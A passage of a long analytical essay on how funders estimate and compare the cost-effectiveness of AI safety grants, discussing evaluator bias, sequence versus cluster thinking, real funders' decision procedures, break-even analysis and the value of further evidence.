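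Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fellowship organisation's existing programme is the best use of a new grant. Suppose also that half of all organisations analyse this question perfectly, and the other half always conclude in favour of their own work. When an organisation reports that its programme is best, the chance that it is right rises only from 20% to 33%. If every organisation analysed the question perfectly, the chance would rise to 100%.

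It matters whether an organisation compared projects before or after choosing one. If a founder compared twenty projects and then started the best one, it isn't suspicious that they rate it highly. It is more suspicious if an organisation began running fellowships when it expected advanced AI in 2060, now expects it in 2029, and still finds that fellowships are best. Lewis suggests looking for changes of mind that should have affected someone's plans but didn't.

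He also warns that bias doesn't refute a claim, because Oliver could be biased and right. To tell bias from inside knowledge, he would check whether insiders predict changes in expert opinion better than outsiders do, and whether people's conclusions depend on which argument they heard first. His examples of convergence include global health and animal welfare but not work on the far future, and he admits this omission may reflect his own bias.

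### Sponsored drug studies and railway forecasts

Health economists have measured how estimates vary with who pays for them. *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) describes a review in which about 95% of 138 industry-sponsored analyses had favourable results, compared with 50% of the others. A 2022 *BMJ* study by Feng Xie and Ting Zhou covered 8,192 analyses from a registry, 29% of them sponsored by companies. After adjusting for other differences between the analyses, Xie and Zhou found that sponsored ones had about twice the odds of reporting a cost below $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life weighted for health). For treatments that cost more and worked better than the alternative, sponsored estimates of the cost per quality-adjusted life-year were 33% lower.

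Selection could explain this gap without any distortion in the calculations. John-Baptiste and Bell point out that companies use early analyses to identify products that would be poor value, so the products that reach publication may really be better. AI safety organisations could similarly abandon their weakest projects before anyone evaluates them. If sponsorship had the same effect on AI safety estimates, a programme that an independent evaluator priced at $5.6 million per basis point would appear to cost $3.7 million. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but the effect could be larger in AI safety, where organisations have far more freedom to choose their inputs than drug companies, which have to start from trial results and published prices.

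Large building projects are a closer parallel, because their promoters forecast the results to win funding. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten, by an average of 20% for roads and 45% for railways. In a later study of traffic on 27 railways and 183 roads, the railways carried on average about half the passengers forecast, while the roads carried about 10% more traffic than forecast. Together, these averages imply that railways cost about three times as much per passenger as forecast, and roads about 10% more per vehicle.

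Flyvbjerg attributes the pattern to optimism and to deliberate misrepresentation by people who want their projects approved. Critics such as Peter Love reply that some of the apparent overruns come from changes made to a project after its approval. That objection applies less to the passenger forecasts. The contrast between roads and railways suggests that the size of the bias depends on the kind of project, so there is no good reason to apply the railway figure to AI safety. Cost forecasts also hadn't improved in 70 years, even though anyone could compare them with the final bill. This is more worrying for AI safety funders, because AI safety estimates don't face that check.

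### Why public evaluation is rare

In a comment on Trazzi's post asking whether AI safety had an equivalent of GiveWell, Chen listed several explanations for the scarcity of public evaluations. Few people can evaluate grants well, and those who can need a thick skin to criticise colleagues publicly in a small field. People in the field also hear about good projects by word of mouth, so they have less need for published evaluations. Large funders gain little from publishing their analyses and expose themselves to criticism if they do. They can show the analyses to their own donors and will get money either way. Zabel added that few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates.

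The shortage of skilled people also affects the funders. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Someone who could do that job would give up a lot of influence by writing public reviews instead.

In one attempt at public evaluation for Manifund, the author spent about 20 hours trying to estimate the value of extra donations to AI safety non-profits. There were more than 50, so the author first sorted them by how they hoped to reduce risk, separating those that develop checks on AI systems from those that try to make the systems themselves safer. The author then chose one group of 13 organisations working on the safety of systems far more capable than people. Six of the 13 were publicly seeking donations, and the author couldn't confidently rank even those. The author concluded that Manifund didn't have the resources to assess every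 organisation individually, and proposed new features for its website instead.

The largest funders' private decisions make it harder for other donors to judge an organisation, because they can't tell why it lacks money from those funders. The funders may have examined it and found a serious problem. But Coefficient Giving also leaves gaps in the budgets of organisations it likes, because its staff haven't had time to reassess them or because the organisations want other sources of income.

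### The case for relying on insiders

An organisation's staff know which of their results were important and which would have happened anyway. An outsider who counts papers and job titles may miss that a fellow's most useful contribution was to abandon a bad research direction. Kidd argues that Coefficient Giving's private assessments may be better than an independent one, since the funder employs many of the field's most experienced evaluators. He notes that experts still disagree about whether training AI systems on human feedback, a standard method, has helped or harmed safety. A specialist in impact measurement with no background in AI could count the method's users accurately and still misjudge whether it helped or harmed.

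Private analyses can also be more candid. A grantmaker can write in an internal memo that a programme depends entirely on one talented person, but would probably leave that out of a public report. Grantees may admit more failures to a funder who keeps them confidential.

These are good reasons to consult insiders, but they don't explain why the organisations' own published claims lack comparison groups or response rates, which can be reported without confidential information. Other donors also can't confirm that the private analyses are candid. Kidd himself said he would fund a GiveWell for AI safety if running MATS didn't give him a conflict of interest.

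### Proposals for the new donors

The money from AI companies weakens Zabel's point that few donors would use public estimates. Pollard cites a rough calculation that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. According to *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, some employees of AI companies receive up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. People who first hear about a project from its fundraisers need an independent assessment more than a large funder with its own staff does.

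*We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) proposes a public database of AI safety projects in which experienced reviewers explain their choices and other users comment. The team began with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Brooks planned to publish every application, review and decision, although applicants can keep some sensitive details private, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. The round rewards people for evaluating projects by setting aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give to projects they choose.

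Brooks acknowledges that poor reviews could direct money to harmful projects, that applicants might optimise for the ratings, and that public criticism could hurt people. He is considering showing negative comments only to verified funders. That would protect applicants, but it would also hide unfavourable evidence from everyone else, much as selective publication does now.

Lewars wants donors to agree on a few measurable targets with each grantee before paying, have the grantee put a probability on each, and score them once a year, failures included. In 2025, his firm did this with a climate advocacy group, which gave itself a 25% chance of protecting one government loan subsidy and a 65% chance of seeing a law on building permits passed. The probabilities discourage a grantee from promising too much or setting only easy targets. But a few results are weak evidence of whether the probabilities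 were honest. A grantee that claims a 60% chance of meeting each of five independent targets, when the real chance is 40%, will still meet at least three of them about a third of the time. And a law that passes might have passed without the grantee. Lewars also sells this kind of monitoring, so he benefits if donors want it.

Training programmes could test their counterfactual impact more directly by comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, a comparison Sempere considered. They already have the application scores, and anyone can find many of the applicants' later jobs and publications online. Most programmes have too few participants to do this alone, so they would have to combine their data. Even then, they would measure only the effect on borderline applicants. Staff at ML4Good, which runs training camps, expect the best three of its 15 participants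 to achieve more than the other 12 together, and the comparison would miss any effect on those three.

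## Should a funder follow the calculation or weigh several judgments?

A funder could support whichever programme has the highest impact estimate after every known correction, or treat the estimate as one consideration among several. Karnofsky, who had argued in 2011 for adjusting rough estimates towards a prior, named these two approaches in 2014 in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*.

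In *sequence thinking*, the funder uses a single model, breaking the decision into questions, making a best guess at each, and accepting whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, the funder considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which option looks best from each, and weighs those conclusions against each other. A perspective can be a detailed model or a crude comparison, such as "plans like this have usually failed".

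Both approaches can use expected-value calculations and consider the same facts, but they differ in how far one consideration can move the decision. Cluster thinkers limit the weight of any perspective that isn't *robust*. Karnofsky calls a perspective robust if its conclusion would probably hold up after more information and thought. For example, cluster thinkers give an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty no more weight than they would if the factor were ten.

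Cluster thinkers often also apply what Karnofsky calls *regression to normality*, which means they require a more robust argument for a stranger action. A funder can do this by including "conventional wisdom is right" among the perspectives it weighs.

Karnofsky considered both styles approximations of an ideal that nobody can carry out. He thought cluster thinking was better for choosing between given options, and sequence thinking was better for generating ideas, discussing them and understanding a subject deeply. He also thought sequence thinking was the scarcer of the two in the world.

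### One choice made both ways

Suppose a funder can support only one of two projects, and a calculation estimates that research programme A has 1,000 times the value of fellowship B for the same money. B has a better track record and a stronger team, and most experts prefer it.

A sequence thinker discounts A's value for each of these three doubts, by 75% for its thin record, 80% for the experts' view and 50% for its team. Together these cuts leave 2.5% of the original figure. A still looks 25 times as good as B, so it gets the grant.

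Larger discounts would reverse the result. In Karnofsky's example, a sequence thinker compares a vaccination charity with one that does research towards space colonisation. The thinker discounts the space charity's value by 95% for speculative inputs, 75% for doubts about its competence, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for track record, which together divide it by 8,000. The discounts for the vaccination charity divide its value by only four. The space charity still wins, so its initial estimate must have been more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccination charity's. With the same discounts, A would lose to B, because A's initial estimate is only 1,000 times as high as B's.

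A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one perspective out of four. The table shows the choice under three sets of weights.

| Perspective | Favours | Equal weights | More weight on the calculation | Most weight on the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | A | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Track record | B | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Expert opinion | B | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Quality of the team | B | 25% | 20% | 15% |
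| **Choice** | | **B** | **B** | **A** |

A wins only if the calculation gets more than half of the weight, whether it favours A by a factor of ten or 1,000. Funders who decide this way rarely write their weights down, so nobody else can tell which weights they used, and the funders may not know either.

The answer also depends on how the funder divides up the evidence. If experts prefer B mainly because they know its record and its team, the three perspectives that favour B largely repeat the same evidence. If the funder counts them once, at 20%, the calculation's 40% outweighs them and A gets the grant. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who commented on the GiveWell post, similarly argued that when combining models, adding a slight variation of one already included can change the answer even though the funder has learned almost nothing.

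### The case for following the calculation

People who write down their assumptions can see where they disagree. If one funder divides A's value by 40 and another by 2,000, they can trace much of the gap to a 20-fold discount for speculative inputs that only one of them applied, and then argue about that discount.

Someone who weighs many impressions is harder to argue with than someone who follows a calculation. Karnofsky admitted that many of his rules of thumb came from experiences he found hard to explain. Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, said this looked very similar to rationalisation, in which a person whose argument has failed produces another. Karnofsky agreed that the two are often hard to tell apart and said he had mistaken each for the other.

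Limiting the weight of each perspective can also hide real differences in scale. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours imagined a cluster thinker who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system and gives a space charity 5 out of 5 for potential impact. If astronomers then discovered that the universe is 10²² times larger, the charity would still score 5 out of 5 and the decision would stay the same. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried that a well-run and transparent opera charity might beat an average vaccination charity because it scored better on most criteria. Karnofsky answered that the limit should rise with certainty, so a well-supported claim of enormous importance can still outweigh everything else.

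Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking usually gives better results but does worse on average, because its mistakes fall where the stakes are highest. Suppose a funder faces 100 choices between A and B. B is always worth 1 unit, while A is worth 1,000 if the calculation is right and nothing if it is wrong. If such calculations are right one time in ten, B is the better choice about 90 times, but always choosing B yields 100 units while always choosing A yields about 10,000. If they are right one time in 10,000, A is worth only a tenth as much as B on average. The break-even point is one in 1,000, so the choice of method depends heavily on whether anyone can tell a chance of 1 in 100 from a chance of 1 in 10,000. Karnofsky disagreed with Wiblin and thought that cluster thinking did better on average too.

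A huge ratio may also be a mistake that more calculation would correct. Carl Shulman, who has written widely on existential risk, pointed out that people often estimate the largest possible gains for one cause and only the direct gains for another. If an evaluator counts effects on future generations for AI safety, for example, they should count them for vaccination as well. Shulman expected the best options in each cause to end up much closer in estimated value. Karnofsky replied that reasonable guesses about such indirect effects can vary so much that they still overwhelm everything else.

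Karnofsky at first resisted the case for helping people in poor countries instead of rich ones, and the case for taking certain global catastrophic risks seriously, because both looked like naive chains of logic. He later learned how much research lay behind them. A funder who judges robustness by first impressions could dismiss a good argument before anyone has had time to test it.

### One wrong link

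A single bad input can ruin a long calculation. Karnofsky's example is an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Hanson gave each of the argument's ten steps a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, the right answer is at least 50,000 times lower. Leaving out a step with that probability would do as much damage. Karnofsky expected such mistakes to make unusual actions look too good more often than too bad, although Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy has the opposite effect. Cluster thinking limits the harm from an error in the calculation, because the calculation is only one of several judgments and its weight is limited.

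In theory, a sequence thinker can include the chance of such an error as another input. Karnofsky objected that the same fallible person then has to estimate that chance. A drunk person who has concluded that jumping from a height is a good idea won't be much safer if they discount that conclusion by an amount they choose while drunk. A firm rule against acting on strange conclusions would protect them better.

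He also expected that most of the good from donations would come through effects nobody had listed, and thought that expert opinion and ordinary morality often predicted the direction of those effects. He found that sequence thinkers tended to settle on one cause early and then debate inputs that no research could improve, such as the value of colonising space. Cluster thinkers had more reason to keep investigating, because any of several smaller questions might change a close decision.

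The outside perspectives are less robust for AI safety than for vaccination. A good track record usually consists of papers, graduates or laws, and experts disagree about how large the danger is. Conventional wisdom is based on little experience of machines that might take power from people. These weaknesses reduce the evidence against the calculation without improving the calculation itself.

The two styles also correspond to different ways of combining models. In a technical supplement, Karnofsky used three models of the value of one action. The most optimistic had a mean of about 156 billion, and the other two had means of about 2,500. If exactly one model is right and all three are equally likely, the action's expected value is about 52 billion. Karnofsky instead took the geometric mean of the three probability distributions, which makes a value very unlikely if even one model gives it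 an extremely low probability. The mean of the combined distribution was about 5,300, which is about ten million times lower than 52 billion.

Cotton-Barratt doubted both rules, because no model is exactly right and different models rarely provide independent evidence. If two confident models disagree wildly, he argued, one of them is badly wrong, and the truth probably isn't halfway between them. A funder choosing between A and B should therefore ask why experts are unimpressed by a programme that is supposedly 1,000 times better. The experts may know of a flaw in the calculation, or may never have considered the benefit that makes the estimate so large.

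### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In Pascal's mugging, the extreme case of one input controlling the result, a stranger's threat becomes more persuasive the more extravagant it is. Wiblin wanted more sequence thinking, but he warned that someone who used nothing else would be open to such muggings and could become "fanatical", meaning that no other consideration could change their mind.

Some philosophers reply that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too. Hayden Wilkinson argued this in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), and Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reached a related result. For example, someone who is certain to save 1,000 lives might be offered a 90% chance of saving 10,000 instead, then an 81% chance of saving 100,000, and so on. Each exchange lowers the probability by a tenth and multiplies the lives by ten. Every exchange looks attractive, but after 200 of them the chance of saving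 anyone is less than one in a billion.

A person who rejects that final gamble must either refuse one of the exchanges or give up transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Refusing an exchange means holding that saving ten times as many lives isn't worth a slightly lower chance of success. Beckstead and Thomas concluded that every theory of uncertain value is reckless, timid or intransitive. A funder who limits the weight of very large benefits is choosing timidity, which may be reasonable but has drawbacks.

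Defenders of AI safety can also deny that their work resembles a mugging. The invented research programme has a 1 in 5,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is higher than an American's chance of dying on the roads in any one year, which is about 1 in 8,500, and people sensibly wear seat belts to reduce that risk. But the chance shrinks with the size of the donation. A $100 donation to the same programme adds only about a 1 in 560 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, although the expected cost per death averted is still $7.

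None of this answers Karnofsky's main worry, which is how well anyone knows the probability. The programme's estimated probability of 1 in 5,600 is far higher than a lottery ticket's 1 in 100 million, but the lottery odds are known reliably, while the programme's figure is the product of five guesses.

### Necessary conditions in AI policy

In 2025, people who work on AI policy argued online about whether sequence thinking leads them to undervalue modest gains. One of them often heard colleagues object that a particular policy or technical win wouldn't matter without some harder achievement. He thought such wins were still worth having, because the harder effort could fail completely and the modest win could then matter for another reason.

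Suppose a reporting law will be useful if countries also sign a treaty, which has a 5% chance of happening. If they don't sign, the law still has a 10% chance of helping in another way. An evaluator who treats the treaty as necessary gives the law a 5% chance of being useful. Including the other possibility raises that to 14.5%.

A critic in the exchange replied that a sequence thinker can add the second route to the model. This seems right, because the mistake is an incomplete model, which better sequence thinking can fix. The defender answered that people who reason this way tend to include too few routes in practice, but nobody in the exchange offered data on this. Cluster thinking has a related problem, since a vague sense that a law "might help somehow" would favour almost any law.

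### Do formulas beat experts?

Psychologists have studied a similar question for decades by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, on outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in almost all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

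These studies support following the calculation less strongly for AI safety than they seem to. Researchers usually chose the weights in their formulas by looking at earlier cases with known results, and AI safety funders have no such cases.

A second advantage of formulas, which doesn't depend on such data, is that they treat the same information the same way every time, unlike experts. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas often beat expert judgement even when they weighted every factor equally, rather than using weights fitted to results.

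Most of these formulas add up a few scores, such as grades and test results, and no single score can outweigh the rest by a factor of 1,000. They therefore resemble cluster thinking with written weights more than a chain of multiplied guesses. The research mainly supports choosing the perspectives and weights in advance and applying them to every applicant. It gives little support to multiplying five invented probabilities or to relying on a funder's unaided impression.

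Some American grants for homelessness services use published scoring rules that award up to 8 points for providing as many homes as promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for raising their incomes. An AI safety funder could publish similar rules for scoring an applicant's track record, team and estimated impact, and require a written explanation for any exception.

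Wiblin's objection applies here too. The studies mostly measured how accurate predictions were across all cases. If a few grants do most of the good, a scoring system could rank ordinary applications well and still miss those few.

### How funders decide

GiveWell comes closest to following a calculation. It sets a cost-effectiveness threshold and tries to fund everything it finds above that level. When it lowered the threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, it expected the change to allow around $90 million of additional grants in a year. The large AI safety funders publish no equivalent figure.

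Karnofsky set out a different approach for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in the 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*. He argued that a philanthropist should accept many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes, much as venture capitalists do. His examples of past hits included the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and the development of the contraceptive pill. A funder looking for hits can't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement before making a grant.

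He had already allowed for such bets in 2014, though backing them seems to conflict with his preference for cluster thinking. He thought a funder should back some unconventional ideas that were probably wrong in their current form, if doing so would help people test and improve them and wouldn't crowd out better bets. A funder with a large budget can back several ideas whose assumptions contradict each other. Limiting the weight given to each argument then limits how much money depends on it.

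Coefficient Giving currently relies heavily on individual judgement in its grantmaking. It says a typical AI safety or biosecurity grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and it mentions a "bar" for grants without giving a number. In its *How we use AI to speed up our work*, a staff member describes back-of-the-envelope calculations as a way to get a rough sense of a project's scope or cost-effectiveness. Its published criteria for AI governance grants have included cost-effectiveness, track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, with no stated weights.

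Longview Philanthropy uses the language of expected value, but its procedure is closer to cluster thinking. *Grantmaking* lists hits-based giving among Longview's principles and describes its goal as "risk-neutral", meaning that Longview cares only about the average outcome and not about how often grants fail. But cost-effectiveness is one of nine questions staff ask early in an investigation. Others include the competence of key people, the track record of similar work and possible harms. At least two staff members must consider a grant exceptional before Longview recommends it. Donors then receive the best case against the grant and numerical predictions about its results. Publishing those predictions later would show how well Longview predicts outputs.

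Rejected applicants learn less. In 2025, an advocacy group complained that Open Philanthropy and Longview had both sent it rejection letters without scores or benchmarks, so it couldn't tell what either funder had expected it to achieve.

Some funders put numbers on their judgements. At the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants for reducing existential risk, reviewers have scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. If one of six reviewers gives an application +5 and the rest give it 0, the average is about 0.8 and the fund rejects it.

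The Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably support the same application. It prefers grants that at least one evaluator is excited about over grants that everyone mildly likes (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Each evaluator, or "recommender", specifies how valuable each further dollar to an applicant would be. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, similarly specifies how much to defer to each recommender. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns allocating money according to these values (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

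Tallinn's weights make a large difference. The fund's main round in 2025 had a main group of six recommenders, a group of three concerned with freedom and a group of three concerned with fairness. The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) work out to allocations of about $4.7 million per recommender in the freedom group, $2.5 million in the main group and $0.6 million in the fairness group. The table shows how the three groups, and a simulated recommender with the average of everyone's views, treated three applicants.

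| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS (AI safety research) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

A group may give an applicant zero even if it sees value in the application, because other recommenders may have already met the applicant's needs. Still, three people were responsible for almost all of PIBBSS's $1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that the recommenders change each round and that new ones may see an application differently.

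The numbers these recommenders enter are summaries of judgement more than calculations of impact. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in the freedom group, writes that he didn't have time to seriously investigate every promising application, even though he worked well beyond the required hours. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) sorts charities into three levels of confidence instead of ranking them precisely, and urges donors not to let anyone tell them they must choose by a formula.

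Because the fund's recommenders write their values down, and may publish them, researchers could eventually use these records to compare the methods. They could estimate each applicant's impact with an explicit model, score each applicant on fixed criteria, and later check whether the model, the scores or the recommenders' values best predicted the applicants' outputs. If one method picked the more productive of two applicants 60% of the time and another did so 50% of the time, researchers would need roughly 400 pairs to detect the difference reliably. The test would also have to include rejected applicants, and it would show only which method best predicts outputs such as research or new laws.

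## Which funding decisions survive the uncertainty?

An estimate can be badly wrong and still lead to the right decision. If the invented research programme really costs $50 million per basis point instead of $5.6 million, a funder who would pay up to $100 million was still right to support it. A decision is *robust* if it stays the same for every plausible set of inputs. Testing for robustness is often easier than improving the estimate, because the funder only needs to know whether each input is above or below the value at which the decision would change, though someone still has to judge which inputs are plausible.

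### How wrong would the inputs have to be?

*Break-even analysis* finds the value at which an input would change the decision. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, calls this a *switching value* and tells officials to calculate it at least for their preferred option. In an example from its *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, a project has benefits of £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £958,000. Subtracting the other costs from the benefits leaves £2.58 million, so the investment could cost 29% more than planned before the project stopped being worthwhile. Officials can then check how often similar projects overrun by that much.

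To do the same for an AI safety grant, a funder needs a minimum standard. Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* offers three. The first is $5.4 million per basis point, which it suggests funders should be eager to pay. The second is $26.7 million, a typical figure for technical safety research, so a project that costs more per basis point is probably a worse use of money than more of that research. The third is about $3 billion, above which it suggests funders should reject any project. That is roughly what a basis point would cost if tens of millions of people worked for decades to remove all existential risk.

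The invented programme costs $10 million, so at $26.7 million per basis point it has to remove only 0.37 basis points, about a fifth of its estimated 1.8. The table shows how low each factor could be with the programme still removing that much, if the other four are right.

| Standard per basis point | Chance of catastrophe | Share of risk addressed | Chance of success | Chance of adoption | Chance it would not have happened anyway |
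|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| $5.4 million | 10.3% | 30.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% | 20.6% |
| $26.7 million | 2.1% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| $3 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The table also shows when a disagreement about AI risk affects the funding decision. With a standard of $5.4 million, the programme fails whether the funder uses the AI experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% from the 2022 tournament. With a standard of $3 billion, it passes on either estimate. The funder needs to know who is right only if the standard is in between, such as $26.7 million.

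Changing one factor at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. With a standard of $26.7 million per basis point, any single factor could fall by 79% without changing the decision, but if all five fell together, each could fall by only about 27%. The standard is also uncertain. The $26.7 million is a median, and Sempere's model implies that $1 million of technical research removes 0.136 basis points on average, or one basis point per $7.4 million. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction should use the average. If the programme's 1.8 basis points is also an average, any single factor could fall by only a quarter without changing the decision.

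A more generous funding standard only slightly raises the chance of harm at which a programme still qualifies. Suppose, as before, that the programme either removes 1.8 basis points or adds five. It meets the $26.7 million standard if the chance of harm is below 21%. It meets the $3 billion standard, which is more than 100 times as generous, if that chance is below 26%. Christian Smith, the former GiveWell analyst, recommends being sceptical of projects that look promising under only one model, such as one that leaves out harm.

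Break-even analysis can also simplify the choice of a prior, because the funder only needs to judge whether the spread of programmes' true values is above a threshold. In the earlier Bayesian example, the programme looked 100 times as good as a typical one, and its adjusted cost was $72 million or $10 million per basis point, depending on the assumed spread. It meets the $26.7 million standard if the spread is more than about 0.7 orders of magnitude, which means that at least a third of programmes differ from the typical one by more than a factor of five.

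HM Treasury also uses switching values for benefits that nobody has priced. The invented programme's risk reduction is 0.05 basis points too small to meet the $5.4 million standard. The programme passes if the funder thinks that the people trained by the programme will reduce the risk by at least that much through their later work.

Some projects would not be worth funding even if they were certain to succeed. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum about the dollar value of reducing existential risk by one basis point applies this reasoning to Ord's figures. Ord puts the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or 0.01 basis points. At $5.4 million per basis point, removing all of that risk would be worth only $54,000. A funder using that standard can reject an expensive asteroid programme without studying its plans, at least if preventing extinction is the only reason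 to support it.

### Which comparisons need fewer guesses?

A funder choosing between two AI safety programmes can often ignore the inputs that nobody can check. Suppose programmes A and B cost the same and address the same part of the risk. A is the invented programme, whose last three factors (10%, 30% and 20%) multiply to 0.6%. B's last three factors (10%, 20% and 10%) multiply to 0.2%. A is three times as good as B whether the chance of a catastrophe is 10% or 0.1%, because both estimates are multiplied by that chance and it cancels when they are compared.

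The ratio between the programmes is still uncertain. If n factors don't cancel, their errors are independent, and each has a 90% interval spanning one order of magnitude, then the ratio's 90% interval spans √n orders of magnitude.

| What the programmes share | Factors left | Width of the ratio's 90% interval | Chance that A is really better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all ten factors treated as independent) | 10 | about 1,450-fold | 69% |
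| Chance of catastrophe and share of risk addressed | 6 | about 280-fold | 74% |
| The same two, and chance of adoption | 4 | 100-fold | 78% |
| Everything except the chance of success | 2 | about 26-fold | 87% |

Cancelling the first two factors raises the chance of choosing correctly by only five percentage points. The greater advantages are that people who disagree completely about AI risk can agree on the ranking, and that evidence can improve the estimates of the remaining factors. If later studies narrowed each of the six to a threefold range, the ratio would have about a 15-fold range, and A would have a 91% chance of being better.

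The factors cancel only if they are the same for both programmes. If A tries to stop AI systems from escaping human control and B tries to stop terrorists from using AI systems to make weapons, the programmes address different risks, so the funder has to estimate both.

No factors cancel when a funder compares an AI safety programme with malaria nets, but the comparison can still be more certain than one between two AI safety programmes. If each of the programme's five factors has a tenfold range and the cost of nets is known exactly, the ratio spans 172-fold, compared with 280-fold for AI safety programmes A and B. But tenfold is probably too narrow for the inputs that nobody can check. If the chance of a catastrophe had a 1,000-fold range and the share of risk addressed had a 100-fold range, the ratio to nets would span 10,000-fold. The ratio between A and B would still span 280-fold, because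 those two inputs cancel.

The invented programme averts an expected death for about $7, compared with $4,300 for nets, so it could still beat nets after a 100-fold error. It could not beat them after the roughly 3,000-fold correction to the chance of a catastrophe that follows from titotal's assumptions about extinction threats. That correction would put both A and B below nets without changing which of the two is better. A decision between causes is therefore more sensitive to error than one within a cause, because a single mistake about AI can affect every AI estimate in the comparison. HM Treasury is stricter still and tells officials to use summary figures such as benefit-cost ratios only to compare options with the same objective.

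### How much is better evidence worth?

If a decision isn't robust, the funder can pay for more evidence before making it. That evidence is worth at most the improvement it brings by changing the decision. With a standard of $3 billion, for example, a study of how likely developers are to adopt the programme's results is worth nothing to the funder unless it could bring the estimated chance below 0.06%. Critics have told GiveWell that stating the uncertainty in each input would help it direct research to the inputs that matter most.

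The possibility of harm can make evidence very valuable. If the invented programme has a 20% chance of adding five basis points of risk, it reduces risk by 0.44 basis points on average, slightly more than the 0.37 that $10 million would buy elsewhere at $26.7 million per basis point. If a study could reveal in advance whether the programme would do harm, the funder would spend the money elsewhere in the harmful cases, and the average reduction would rise to about 1.5 basis points. At the same price, that improvement is worth about $29 million, nearly three times the grant. A study that was right four times out of five would still be worth about $17 million. Both values depend on the assumed size of the harm, and a study that accurate may be impossible.

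Evidence can also help by improving a ranking. In titotal's simulation of 30 interventions, the top-ranked one saves 85 lives per $1 million if the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 200 lives. If better research cuts the standard deviation to 50, the top-ranked one saves 181.

With a budget of $100 million, the funder would save 8,500 lives using the poor estimates. Using the better ones, it could save the same number with $47 million. It could therefore spend up to $53 million on evaluation, or almost $1.8 million per intervention, and still save at least as many lives as it would using the poor estimates.

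The amount worth spending on research grows with the funder's budget, although the research costs about the same for everyone. The Long-Term Future Fund moves about $3 million a year, according to Manifund. In the simulation, a funder that size could justify spending at most about $53,000 on researching each of 30 interventions. With the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, the limit would be about $6.2 million each. Small funders therefore gain most from evaluations they can share.

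No amount of research seems likely to cut the errors in AI safety estimates to a quarter of their size. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, they agreed with researchers from another pair 68% of the time, counting only judgements in which they had strong confidence. Agreement reached 77% in the final set, which also left out proposals with similar scores.

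In titotal's model, two evaluators with independent errors of 200 lives would agree about 56% of the time, and two with errors of 50 would agree about 80% of the time. The researchers' agreement started slightly below 56% and stayed below 80% even after Baig and colleagues removed the harder comparisons. A funder can't leave out the harder comparisons, because the best applications may be close in quality. But a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so a longer investigation might do better. In titotal's model, raising agreement to 68% on all proposals would still be worth over a third of the budget.

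Agreement among the researchers also doesn't show whether they share the same errors, and nobody could determine the chance of a catastrophe by reading proposals, however long they spent.

Research also loses value while a funder waits for evidence. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20% a year, it loses about 2% in a month and 20% in a year. A month's investigation is therefore easy to justify if it has a reasonable chance of changing a large grant. A funder can also make a small first grant and decide on the rest later. HM Treasury recommends planning for this kind of flexibility when a project is very uncertain or hard to reverse. It warns, however, that estimating the value of flexibility requires probabilities that can make the analysis look more accurate than it is.

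### Does spreading the money help?

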